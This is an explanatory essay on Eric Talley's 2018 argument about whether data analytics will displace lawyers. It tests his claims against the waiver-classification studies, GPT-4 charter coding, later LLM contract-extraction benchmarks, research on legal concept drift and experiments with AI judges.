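# Eric Talley's "Is the Future of Law a Driverless Car?" and what later legal AI shows about it

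## What the essay argues

*Is the Future of Law a Driverless Car?* (2018) is an essay by the American legal scholar Eric Talley on how data analytics will affect legal practice. Data analytics means using large bodies of data to draw inferences and make predictions. In law, the data are mostly text, such as contracts, company charters and court opinions. Talley expects these methods to keep spreading through legal work, including work that has so far depended on human judgment, but he doubts that they will replace much of the profession.

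Talley is a law professor at Columbia University with a PhD in economics. He began applying quantitative methods to legal texts around 2008. In *Interview with Columbia Law Professor Eric Talley*, he told Bryla that his paper of about 2011 was probably among the first to analyse contracts with machine learning, a set of techniques in which a program finds patterns in data without step-by-step rules.

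The *Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics* published the essay on 16 May 2018, in volume 174, issue 1, at pages 183–205. The issue came out of a June 2017 seminar on empirical methods for the law in Syracuse, Italy, and Engel and Schweizer (2018) wrote the preface, *Empirical Methods for the Law*. RePEc, an index of economics publications, lists two comments after the essay, "Emerging Tools for a 'Driverless' Legal System" by the economist Elliott Ash and "Will AI Eat ELS?" by the law professor Michael Livermore, where ELS stands for empirical legal studies. According to the research project COHUBICOL, legal products built on GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, reached the market only from March 2023, so Talley was writing about an older type of machine.

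The driverless car of the title stands for law practised without lawyers. A passenger in such a car states a destination and is taken there, and Talley asks whether clients will one day get legal results in the same way. Ash (2018) reads the image this way in *Submission to the Commission for Justice in Wales*, citing Talley for a discussion of a "driverless" legal system and adding that such a system might include legal rules written in formal logic for computers to apply directly. The essay is not about road accidents. Talley (2019) deals with those separately in *Automatorts*, where he asks how accident law should adapt to autonomous vehicles.

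### The argument, step by step

The essay's abstract lays out the argument in six sentences, beginning with the claim that data analytics are changing law quickly enough to challenge "its survival as a vibrant profession for natural persons". Many people were making similar claims at the time. Remus and Levy, who examined lawyers' work task by task in 2017, quote one forecast that artificial intelligence would soon make answering a legal question as simple as running a search.

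Talley accepts much of this. He argues that analytics will keep entering law, "even in domains heretofore dominated by human decision-makers", and demonstrates the point by using machine learning to find fiduciary waivers. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty towards their company, and a waiver relaxes part of it. A corporate opportunity waiver, for instance, lets insiders take certain business opportunities without first offering them to the company. Such provisions matter to investors, and recognising one takes some legal training. Rauterberg and Talley (2016) had already described a program that does this in *A Machine Learning Classifier for Corporate Opportunity Waivers*.

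The waiver search is good evidence that a program can do a piece of legal reading that once needed a lawyer. It is weaker evidence about the rest of legal work, because many legal tasks, such as advising a company on whether to grant the waiver, have no correct answer to check against. In the search, the waiver is either in the document or not, and a second lawyer can check.

Despite the power of these methods, Talley remains "doubtful that data analytics will substantially displace law", for two reasons. First, the most powerful methods, as applied to law, require human practitioners "to train, calibrate, and supervise machine classifiers". Second, law's "normative/prescriptive commitments are irreducibly dynamic and complex", and he considers these traits a poor match for algorithmic prediction. A normative commitment is a view about what people ought to do or what a court ought to require,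 rather than a description of what they have done.

The need for human trainers comes from the limits of the best techniques available when Talley wrote, and a better technique could remove it. The claim about norms is meant to hold whatever the technique, as the word "irreducibly" indicates. Either reason could therefore fail without the other. For example, someone could concede that machines no longer need lawyers to train them and still hold that law changes in ways no machine will predict.

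The conclusion is imprecise. The abstract gives no date and no number for "substantially", and "displace law" could mean fewer lawyers, less valuable lawyers or a legal system that runs without human judgment. Talley's opening worry about a profession for natural persons suggests he means lawyers' work, which is the most testable reading.

### How a classifier learns, and how a large language model differs

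Talley's first reason relies on the concept of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Here the items are documents or clauses, and the categories are "contains a waiver" and "does not contain a waiver".

Lawyers first read a sample of documents and label each one, which produces the training data. Software then turns each document into numbers, in the simplest systems by counting how often words and phrases occur. The classifier multiplies each count by a weight for that word or phrase and adds up the results into a score. A high score means "waiver". The weights are arbitrary at the start, so the scores are useless. The training procedure compares the scores with the lawyers' labels, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. Phrases such as "renounces any interest" would end up with large positive weights, without anyone writing a rule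 about them, if they occur mostly in documents that the lawyers marked as waivers.

Ash describes the same process for court decisions. The model learns from pairs of evidence and decision in earlier cases, and gradually approximates the rule the judges were using. If the approximation is close, it predicts many cases correctly. But a classifier reproduces the labels it was trained on, so it repeats errors made by careless labellers and, as Ash warns, bias in judges' decisions. It also has no examples to draw on when a drafter invents wording unlike anything in the sample.

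After training, someone still has to choose the cut-off between "waiver" and "no waiver", which is usually part of calibration. Suppose 1,000 documents contain 100 waivers. With a low cut-off, the program might flag 150 documents, 95 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of real waivers that it finds, is then 95 percent, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is about 63 percent. With a high cut-off, it might flag only 70 documents, about 68 of them correctly. Precision rises to 97 percent, but recall falls to 68 percent because the program misses 32 waivers. The better setting depends on whether missing a waiver is worse than spending an hour on false alarms, which a lawyer who knows the deal is well placed to judge. Someone then supervises the program by reading the doubtful cases, catching the errors and noticing when the drafting style has changed enough to require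 new labels.

Talley stresses that useful training sets have to be labelled by hand, which takes "really good, old-school lawyering". He told Bryla that good data scientists were scarce when he started but are now plentiful, and that what is scarce now is knowledge of the law. On this account, automation removes the need for legal drudgery but creates demand for legal skill, so it complements lawyers and makes their work more valuable rather than replacing them.

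A large language model, or LLM, can do the same task but is trained differently. Its developers train it on a vast amount of general text, only a small part of it legal, mostly by having it predict the next word. They then train it further to follow written instructions. To find waivers, a lawyer gives the LLM a document and asks in writing whether the document allows directors to take business opportunities without offering them to the company first. No one has to label hundreds of examples beforehand, and a new question requires only new instructions, whereas a classifier would need a new set of labelled documents.

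Using an LLM still requires some work from a lawyer. Somebody has to decide what counts as a waiver and define it precisely, and a borderline provision is as hard to describe as it is to label. Somebody also has to read some of the documents and compare their answers with the LLM's to find out how accurate it is. But checking a model usually takes far fewer labels than training one, and this is where LLMs most challenge Talley's argument.

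### Which tasks Talley gives to the machine

The essay's abstract divides legal work roughly into finding, which machines can take over, and deciding, which they cannot. Software can identify a provision in a body of documents, but people still prepare and oversee the program and handle any question that depends on what the law ought to require.

In August 2018, three months after the essay came out, Talley distinguished more sharply between the legal work that machine learning would overtake and the work it would not. He did so in *Decoding the Data Revolution*, a magazine-style Columbia Law School feature on AI in law. His example was due diligence, in which lawyers for a company buying another search the target's contracts and records for anything that could affect the price or stop the deal. Law firms have traditionally given much of this reading to junior lawyers, called associates.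 Talley said that if legal practice were only "a bunch of associates in a room" doing due diligence, machine learning had "already overtaken much of that". He added that it would not overtake "which decisions you make based on that information".

The claim about due diligence was plausible in 2018. According to COHUBICOL, a contract-analysis system called DiligenceEngine, later renamed Kira, had been on sale since 2010. Ash wrote in 2018 that programs extracted contract terms faster than human readers and were becoming just as reliable.

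The other half of Talley's remark is less secure, because reading sometimes involves deciding. An associate who skims 400 supply contracts and reports the six that matter has already judged what matters, and the partner relies on that judgment when deciding. When a program produces the list, some of that judgment moves into the program or its instructions. The distinction between reading and deciding works best when the search is for something clearly defined, such as a waiver, and less well when the request is to find whatever looks risky.

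In the same feature, Talley's colleague Joshua Mitts, who worked as a software developer before law school, describes machine learning as a way of "breaking up the cartel of law firms" whose partners keep their experience in their heads. In his example, a lawyer who can search 10,000 deals at once does not need to ask the opinion of a partner who has handled 500. Mitts also expects ambitious lawyers to use the tools to open niche practices, in wills or landlord-tenant disputes, and to reach poorer communities that the profession has served badly. Columbia Law School rightly presents the two men as allies who see more opportunity than threat, but Mitts's example fits poorly with Talley's division of work between machines and lawyers. Talley gives machines the reading that associates do and leaves the decisions to lawyers, whereas Mitts's database replaces a senior lawyer's opinion, which is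 closer to a decision.

Ash would give the machine a larger role. He imagines a "robot clerk" that tells a judge what earlier judges would probably have decided, as one input to the ruling. Cases near 50/50 would be left wholly to the judge. Talley objects that law keeps changing. The feature paraphrases him as saying that the common law has an unpredictability that will always remain human, and it contrasts law with chess, where the rules never change.

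### What would count against the two reasons

Talley's claim that the best methods need lawyers to train, calibrate and supervise them combines three claims that can be tested separately. The claim about training is the most vulnerable. If an LLM with written instructions finds waivers as accurately as a classifier trained on lawyers' labels, the best method no longer depends on those labels. The claim about supervision could be tested by comparing a system working alone with the same system plus a reviewing lawyer, on documents whose correct answers are known. Talley's claim would be weaker if the review didn't improve the results, and weaker still if it introduced errors.

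This reason could also be true without supporting the conclusion. A handful of lawyers could label the documents used to train a system that then takes over the reading done by several hundred associates. Machines would still need lawyers, but not many. The profession's protection depends on how much human work remains and how much new work, if any, cheaper legal services bring in.

The claim about law's changing commitments needs different evidence and can be read in two ways. The first is that programs that learn from old cases will predict badly when the law shifts. To test this, one could take a system whose training data end before a change in doctrine, measure its accuracy on cases decided afterwards, and give experienced lawyers the same exercise. Lawyers also mispredict cases after new rulings, so a drop in the machine's accuracy proves little by itself. If the machine lost no more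 accuracy than the lawyers did, Talley's point would fail. If the gap narrowed steadily from one generation of models to the next, that would already cast doubt on the word "irreducibly". LLMs complicate the test because a user can paste the new ruling into the prompt, and a 2018 classifier could not use a ruling supplied that way.

On the other reading, the claim is about judgment. Even a perfect forecast of what a judge will do does not show whether the judge ought to do it, so evidence against this version would have to come from the quality of the machine's reasoning. For instance, experienced judges might read opinions on unsettled questions without knowing who or what wrote them, and find the machine's reasons as good as their colleagues'. A defender of human judging could still reply that such decisions should be made by people who are accountable for them. That may be right, but it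 is an argument about who should hold authority, while the argument in Talley's abstract is based on what algorithms do badly.

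## Finding waivers in company documents, by trained classifier and by GPT-4

Talley has searched company documents for fiduciary waivers in two projects, published about a decade apart. In the first, he and a co-author trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and in the second, he and a different co-author gave GPT-4 written instructions. The work people still had to do in each project directly tests the essay's claim that the best methods need lawyers to train and supervise them.

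The first project looked for corporate opportunity waivers. Delaware, the legal home of many US public companies, has allowed these since 2000, and eight other states have followed. Rauterberg and Talley explain in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (2017) that the statutes leave companies largely free to choose where to put a waiver. It may be in the charter, the bylaws, a contract or a board resolution, so a thorough search has to cover most of what companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The wording also varies, from waivers for a single director to waivers for all directors and officers, and from a short list of business types to everything the law allows.

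### The trained classifier

Rauterberg and Talley began with a copy of EDGAR, the SEC's public database, which held more than 21 million filings. They used a keyword search to find every passage in which a phrase such as "business opportunity" appeared in the same sentence as a word such as "waive", "renounce" or "disclaim". The search was deliberately broad, and it returned 10,682 passages, many of them irrelevant.

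They then labelled 1,000 randomly chosen passages by hand with a small group of trained research assistants, recording 41 facts about each, including how the company had adopted the waiver, whom it covered and how far it went. To catch inconsistent coding, they gave some passages to more than one assistant. About 62 percent of the passages disclosed a real waiver.

The software then had to turn the text into numbers, which Rauterberg and Talley explain in their 2016 companion note with a nursery rhyme. The program strips out punctuation and cuts words down to their stems, so that "walking" and "walked" both become "walk". It counts how often each stem appears in each document. Raw counts would give too much influence to words like "the", so it converts each count into a weight:

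weight = (uses of the word in this document ÷ uses in all documents) × ln(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

The first factor is large when a word's uses are concentrated in one document, and the second is large when few documents contain the word at all. The example treats five lines as five documents: "Hickory, dickory, dock", "The mouse ran up the clock", "The clock struck one", "The mouse ran down", and "Hickory, dickory, dock" again. In the second line the weights come out like this:

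| Word | Uses in this line, out of all uses | Lines containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.5 × ln(5/3) = 0.26 |
| mouse | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.5 × ln(5/2) = 0.46 |
| up | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 1 × ln(5/1) = 1.61 |

"Up" counts about six times as much as "the", although "the" appears twice. (The note itself prints 0.112 for "the", because it puts ln(5/3) at 0.223 when the correct value is 0.511.)

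With thousands of passages, this produces a huge table made up mostly of zeros. Singular value decomposition compresses the table by finding combinations of words that account for most of the differences between documents and giving each document a score on each combination. Two scores per line are enough for the rhyme. The two "Hickory" lines get identical scores, the two mouse lines get similar ones, and the scores for "The clock struck one" are unlike the rest. For the waivers, Rauterberg and Talley kept 14 scores per passage. With too few scores, the classifier would miss real differences, and with too many, it would fit chance patterns in the 1,000 examples and do worse on new text.

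The last step was to fit the classifier, a logistic regression, to the hand labels. It turns a weighted sum of the 14 scores into a probability that the passage discloses a waiver. Because every score mixes many words, a lawyer can't tell from the fitted weights which phrase made a passage look like a waiver.

With the cut-off set at 50 percent, the classifier flagged 630 of the 1,000 passages, 595 of them correctly, and missed 30 of the 625 real disclosures. Its recall was 95.2 percent (595 of 625), and its precision was 94.4 percent (595 of 630). It classified 93.5 percent of all 1,000 passages correctly.

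Those figures overstate the classifier's performance because it was tested on the same passages it had learned from. To correct for this, the authors split the labelled passages at random, trained the classifier on about three quarters and tested it on the rest. They did this 1,000 times. Average accuracy fell only to 92.5 percent and average recall to 94.4 percent. The lowest accuracy in any split was 86.8 percent.

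This is strong evidence about passages like the ones in the sample. It doesn't cover waivers that the keyword search missed, since those never reached the classifier. Recall across all company filings must be somewhat lower than 94 percent, but nobody measured how much lower.

Rauterberg and Talley also reread all 65 passages on which the classifier and the human coders disagreed, and sided with the coders in about 80 percent of them. By that count, the classifier had made about 52 mistakes and the coders about 13, so the classifier was also useful for checking the coders' work. Rauterberg and Talley then corrected the labels, retrained the classifier and ran it on the full set, finding 6,859 disclosures from 1,592 companies.

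The project closely fits the essay's description. People with legal training labelled the examples, chose the settings and investigated the disagreements, and as a result they had to read only about a tenth of the passages.

### GPT-4 with written instructions

The second project concerned officer exculpation waivers, charter provisions that free officers from paying damages for some breaches of the duty of care. Delaware had let companies protect directors this way since 1986 and extended the option to officers on 1 August 2022. Many law firms urged clients to adopt the new waivers, but Frankenreiter and Talley found in *Sticky Charters* (2026) that by the end of July 2024 only 459 of the 2,150 companies with liability waivers, about 21 percent, had one that covered officers.

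To find the waivers, Frankenreiter and Talley needed to read 5,651 charters and charter amendments from 2,296 companies. They still used trained classifiers to help assemble this collection, by separating charters from other filings and full charters from partial amendments, but they prepared no training examples for reading the waivers.

They wrote two sets of instructions. In the first, they asked GPT-4 whether a document contained a liability waiver and, if so, to copy out its text. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in early tests it missed more waivers in long documents. The researchers therefore split any charter longer than about 1,900 words into segments. They split only at the ends of paragraphs and made neighbouring segments overlap by at least one full paragraph and about 200 words, so that a waiver at a boundary would usually appear whole in one of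 them. They counted a charter as having a waiver if GPT-4 answered "yes" for any segment.

In the second query, GPT-4 received only the extracted text and had to determine whether it protected directors alone or officers as well. The instructions for this query included a legal rule, which was to ignore indemnification, a company's promise to cover the losses of someone who is sued, because that differs from removing the liability itself.

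Frankenreiter and Talley put the cost of the coding at $1,050, including work on the instructions and preliminary tests, and estimate that manual coding would have cost about ten times as much. They assume that a manual coder would spend five minutes on each charter and earn $13 an hour, which comes to 471 hours and about $6,100 for 5,651 charters. The rest of their estimate covers training the coders and having some charters read twice.

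Even with explicit instructions, GPT-4 confused indemnification with exculpation, mostly when the text it had extracted contained both. The researchers therefore reread every charter it had coded as protecting people other than directors, and corrected the coding of 56. That left 510 charters in the group, so GPT-4 had got roughly one in ten wrong. Rereading 510 charters at the assistants' rate would cost about $550, so the method is still cheap with supervision included.

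Two research assistants then read 120 randomly selected charters, 60 each, for comparison with the finished dataset:

| Finished dataset | Assistants: no waiver | Assistants: directors only | Assistants: directors and officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Directors only | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Directors and officers | 0 | 2 | 17 |

The dataset and the assistants agree on 116 charters, or 97 percent. The dataset includes 64 of the 66 waivers the assistants found, for a recall of 0.97, and no false ones, for a precision of 1. It also includes all 17 waivers that protect officers, for a recall of 1, but wrongly lists two others as covering officers, which lowers precision to 17 out of 19, or 0.89. The perfect recall is based on only 17 cases, and a method that missed one officer waiver in eight on average would still find all 17 about one time in ten.

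These scores measure GPT-4's output after its supervisors had made 56 corrections, so the raw output would have scored lower. Human review still missed some errors, since both false reports of officer coverage were in the group that the authors had reread by hand.

Frankenreiter and Talley describe these results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction they call the method's accuracy "as strong as or stronger than traditional manual processes". In footnote 126 they write that ChatGPT's performance "notably lagged behind that of our human coders" and that such work needs significant human supervision. Their data support the footnote, since the assistants were right in all four disagreements. A research assistant also did better than the automated system in a separate test of collecting charter amendments from a sample of 100 companies. The assistant found 29 of 32 known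 amendments and the system found 26, missing the others mostly because it could not read scanned images. The introduction's claim might hold against a large team of tired coders working for months, but the study did not test that.

Labelled training data was no longer necessary for reading waivers, so the essay's claim about training no longer held for that task. Its claim about supervision still did, at least for GPT-4. The two projects looked for different waivers, so GPT-4's 97 percent against the classifier's 92.5 percent does not show that GPT-4 reads them better. Most of the liability waivers in the GPT-4 project protect only directors and closely follow the wording of the statute, which probably makes them easier to spot.

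### Whether newer models need less checking

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models need less preparation. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models each contract whole, in a single query, and asked for 26 items from it. Lawyers had labelled the 24 test contracts, and at least two had reviewed each one. Working without examples, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached recall of 0.86 to 0.90 but precision of only 0.69 to 0.78, so 22 to 31 percent of what they reported was wrong by the study's scoring. Some of those errors are probably harmless, because the scoring could reject a correct date written in a different format.

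The same study further weakens the case for human labelling. Lincoln and colleagues, who work for the legal software company Onit, also tested the company's own smaller model, trained on 89,517 examples. A large language model had labelled the examples, and other models had filtered the labels. The Onit model came out slightly ahead, with precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.87, but the test set was small and Onit has an interest in the result. Even so, the result shows that a competitive specialised model can be trained without lawyers labelling the training examples, although lawyers still had to label the test set.

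*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) also found false alarms in a larger test, which asked four models about 41 types of clause in 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6 percent of the clauses that were present and wrongly reported 11.8 percent of those that were absent. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4.5 percent but wrongly reported 19.1 percent. A buyer worried about a hidden liability might prefer Gemini and accept the extra reading. Choosing a cut-off for a trained classifier involves the same trade-off between missed clauses and false alarms.

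Finding a clause is also easier than reporting it accurately. Yadav and Gurugubelli had another AI model compare each extracted clause with the experts' version, and it marked about half as wrong. The standard was strict and counted a dropped exception as an error, so this rate does not mean that half the answers were useless. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used a strict standard, counting an answer as correct only if it contained every word the experts had marked. The best of its 19 models scored 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Liu and colleagues call most of the models comparable to junior legal assistants, but they scored the models against expert annotations, not against juniors doing the same task.

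A strong model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with law. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to say whether contract clauses contained a covenant not to sue, a promise not to bring certain claims. With standard instructions that included worked examples, it answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses, and its accuracy was 53.9 percent. When the researchers removed the examples, leaving only the rule, the clause and the question, its accuracy rose to 92.9 percent. Two Claude models had scored above 87 percent with the original instructions. Nobody could have predicted this from GPT-5.4's general ability, so a law firm would have to test the exact combination of model and instructions it planned to use.

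Error rates are worse when the task requires more than locating a provision. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), models checked contracts against a company's own policies. Models working without examples typically had precision between 15 and 50 percent, so at least half of the violations they reported were false alarms. A system that first turned the policies into logical rules did better, at 48 to 84 percent. In *ContractScrub*, a 2026 test of final proofreading, models looked for faults such as wrong cross-references and misused defined terms in contracts that experienced lawyers had prepared. Only one leading model had average recall above 0.60, and the others missed at least four in ten of the planted errors on average.

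A newer study by the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI products with a control group of lawyers. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the products collectively beat the lawyers at extracting data from documents. The lawyers did better at research in EDGAR and at redlining (marking up changes to a contract).

*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) goes further and is the best counterweight to footnote 126. The researchers used a language model to extract statements from companies' privacy policies and classify them. A person classified a sample of the same statements without seeing the model's answers. Where the two disagreed, a second person picked the more accurate answer without knowing which was the model's. The model's answers were picked significantly more often in four categories, and the human's in none. This suggests that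 for some kinds of coding, a human reviewer who overrules the model would make the data worse. But the sample contained only statements the model had found, so the test could not detect any it had missed.

This evidence suggests that the need for checking has shrunk most for narrow questions with clear answers, and much less for open-ended review. None of these studies repeats the officer-waiver search with a 2026 model, so it is unknown how many of the 56 corrections would still be necessary. Researchers who build legal datasets still check heavily. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), versions of Claude Opus up to 5.0 located legal provisions and proposed how to code them, and a researcher compared every entry with the original law before accepting it. That may be more caution than the task requires. The most relevant comparison is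 between a model alone and a model with a lawyer reviewing its work. On this comparison, Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark* reports that lawyers working with its extraction tool outperform by 5 percent or more. Harvey sells the tool, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

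## Predicting and deciding cases when the law changes

Talley's second reason is that legal rules, unlike those of chess, keep changing. Columbia Law School's feature gives Supreme Court rulings as the most conspicuous example. It adds that such shifts often come with new political currents and social changes, which machine learning is "slow to recognize". This is a weaker claim than the essay's "irreducibly", because machine learning could get faster at recognizing these changes.

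Much of what lawyers sell is prediction. Katz (2013) pointed out in *Quantitative Legal Prediction* that questions like "Do I have a case?" and "What is our likely exposure?" are requests for forecasts. Katz expected software to take over a growing share of this work, but listed the legal system's volatility as one of the limits.

Talley's reason can be read to mean either that programs trained on old cases predict badly once the law changes, or that choosing what the law should be is not prediction at all.

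### How a ruling makes a model out of date

Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes new cases differ from those a model learned from. In an invented example, a government agency wins 80 of every 100 appeals against its decisions, and a crude model predicts "agency wins" every time, so it is right 80 percent of the time. Then a higher court tells judges to stop deferring to the agency's reading of the statute, and the agency starts winning only half its cases. The model keeps making the same prediction and is now right 50 percent of the time.

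Retraining does not fix this immediately. Suppose the developers add 100 new cases to the 1,000 old ones. The agency has won 850 of the 1,100, or 77 percent, so the model still predicts "agency wins" with almost the same confidence as before. A lawyer who reads the ruling knows the same day that the old cases are no longer a guide. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, quotes the scholar Reuben Binns on this difference: in machine learning, "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". The developers could discard the old cases, but someone would have to notice the ruling and work out which cases it affects.

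Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, makes the same point with the board game Go. If the champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Fagan concludes that machine learning will do well in static areas of law and need constant updating elsewhere. But AlphaGo's disadvantage in this example is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly the program can learn the new rules.

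A Ukrainian study gives an idea of the size of the problem. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used 428,000 court decisions from three periods: before the war, after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Ovcharov trained models on one period and tested them on all three. These were language models of an older and much smaller kind than GPT-4. They read the facts section of each decision and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. The best-known comparison in the results comes from the larger general-purpose model, scored by its average F1 across the three outcomes, out of 100:

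| Training cases | Score on 2008–2013 cases | Score on 2022–2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 59.1 |

The model trained on pre-war cases scored 27 points lower on wartime cases than on pre-war ones. Roughly 18 of those points reflect out-of-date training. The other nine reflect wartime cases being harder to predict, since even the model trained on wartime cases scored only 59.1 on them.

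The model trained on wartime cases did as well on pre-war cases as the model trained on pre-war cases. Ovcharov's explanation is that legislatures add new statutes more often than they abolish old ones, so recent decisions still contain much of the old law. When Ovcharov trained the general-purpose models on the three periods in date order, their wartime scores rose by 16.5 to 19 points and their pre-war scores did not fall. Lawyers did not have to label the cases for this training, because a program extracted the outcomes from the text of the decisions.

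The scores deserve less weight than the pattern. Courts write the facts section as part of the decision, so its wording may hint at the result, which makes the task easier than forecasting a pending case. A simpler method based on word counts, like the one Rauterberg and Talley used for waivers, beat the neural models within every period, but it also lost about 28 points between pre-war and wartime cases. Ovcharov did not test any Ukrainian lawyers on the same task.

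### How well lawyers forecast

The missing comparison matters because lawyers may be poor forecasters too. In the classic test, published in 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues collected predictions from legal experts and a statistical model before the US Supreme Court heard each case of one term. The model used a few general features, such as which lower court the case came from, and ignored the legal arguments, but it predicted more of the outcomes correctly than the experts did.

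That result is stronger evidence against the experts than for the model, because the Court's membership had not changed for eight years, which made past votes an unusually good guide. In 2017, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman tested a model on nearly two centuries of Supreme Court decisions, a harder test because the justices and the doctrines changed many times over that period. Their model updated itself over time and used only information available before each decision. It did better than simple rules such as always guessing the more common outcome.

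Fagan, who stresses the limits of machines, concedes that people cannot perfectly predict the future either. If lawyers seldom predict that a court will overrule a precedent, the unpredictability of law is no reason to prefer their forecasts to a machine's. Lawyers have the advantage after the overruling, because they can read one opinion and change their advice the same day.

### Giving a model the new rule

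An LLM can do something similar without retraining if a lawyer pastes the new ruling into its instructions. In the agency example, a single document would outweigh 1,000 old cases, which Binns thought new data could not do. A person or a search tool still has to find the ruling, and the model has to read it correctly.

Language models in 2025 often misread rulings that overturned precedent. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier decisions and asked which decisions the Court had overruled. Across 236 pairs of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. The scoring was strict, and a model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit. But GPT-5 also made errors on the easier question of whether an opinion had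 overruled a specific earlier case, wrongly answering no for 55 of the 236 pairs.

The models seem to have had more trouble with old cases than with new ones. GPT-5 was right for 82 percent of the pairs from 1954 to 2025 but only 35 percent of those from 1810 to 1881, although there were just 17 pairs in the older group. Many of the modern cases were probably in the models' training data, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle a ruling issued last week. In practice the task would often be easier, because a lawyer who pastes in a new ruling usually knows what it overruled and can tell the model.

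The claim about accuracy is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, but legal changes are still hard for both lawyers and machines to predict.

### Language models as judges

Testing the claim about judgment requires evidence of how AI decides cases, and the best-known experiment is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, without success.

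In a 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a follow-up on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner calls the AI a formalist, meaning it applies legal rules strictly and leaves fairness or sympathy aside. He is not sure this is a virtue, because law students are formalists too and few people would want them as judges.

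In these experiments the model applied existing law well, which should worry anyone who thinks judges are needed mainly for consistency. The results are less relevant to Talley's concern, because neither experiment asked the model whether a precedent should be overruled. If LLMs are formalists by default, they would be poor at changing the law, since a judge who always follows precedent never overrules one. But they might overrule a bad precedent if their instructions gave them the power to do so. The judges' departures from precedent are not obviously a good model of legal development either, since a defendant's likeability is a bad reason to change the law.

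*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares LLMs' criminal sentences with the average sentence that a group of judges chose, because nobody knows the correct one. Every LLM was closer to the average than the judges were, but this is easier than it sounds. Suppose four judges choose two, four, six and eight years. Their average is five, and they miss it by two years on average. A program that always answered "six years" would miss by only one. Being close to the average is useful if the aim is to reduce disparities between judges, but it doesn't show whether the average sentence is right or should change.

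Consistency also depends on the kind of question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs' interpretations of legal text were unstable and diverged from human judgments. Courts have the most room to develop the law where its wording is disputed, so this failure bears more directly on Talley's argument than the success with jurisdiction does. However, these were 2025 models, and developers can improve stability.

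The quality of legal reasoning is difficult to judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored models' reasoning about European human rights cases. Their agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three LLMs scoring the same reasoning agreed with one another much more, at 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The human scorers did agree on which of three experimental set-ups produced the best reasoning. In a blind comparison of human and machine opinions, it would therefore be better to ask experts which opinion is stronger than to ask them to score each one out of five.

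### Whether machines should decide

The agency example shows the problem with deciding cases by prediction. If the higher court had ruled by predicting what courts usually do, it would have ruled for the agency, which wins 80 percent of the time, and the law would not have changed. In *The Law and Big Data*, Devins, Felin and colleagues (2017) warned of this kind of loop, in which the legal system comes to reflect the data meant to describe it.

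Although an LLM's training consists largely of predicting words, a judge can ask it for the best argument against a precedent instead of the likely result. Talley is right that forecasting a decision differs from making one, but this doesn't establish that a machine can only forecast. The remaining dispute is about who should have the authority to decide.

In 2016 the Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie predicted a "legal singularity", when enough data and better methods of inference would "make legal uncertainty obsolete" (quoted in Pasquale 2019, *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*). Abdi Aidid and Alarie developed the idea in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. Markou, a critic, summarises their vision as a legal order in which practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Aidid and Alarie see uncertainty as a cause of injustice because it puts legal advice beyond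 the reach of ordinary people and lets the powerful exploit unclear rules.

Aidid and Alarie also have a good reply to people who defend human judgment in the abstract. They cite studies suggesting that US federal courts make predictable errors that especially affect women and people of colour. They add that if legal reasoning is a form of experiment, it is carried out on somebody's life, liberty or property. For their technical evidence, however, they report accuracy above 90 percent for models of only one tax doctrine, which concerns transactions with no real economic purpose beyond saving tax. That doesn't show that a model could settle questions on which the law is still changing.

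Others are already selling machine decisions. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that their system, Arbitrus, decides private arbitrations as well as human arbitrators do, for $10,000 instead of $100,000. They make the product, so their claim about quality needs an independent test. Arbitration is still a sensible place to start. The parties can agree to the system in advance, and an award normally binds only them, so a mistake does not become law for everyone else.

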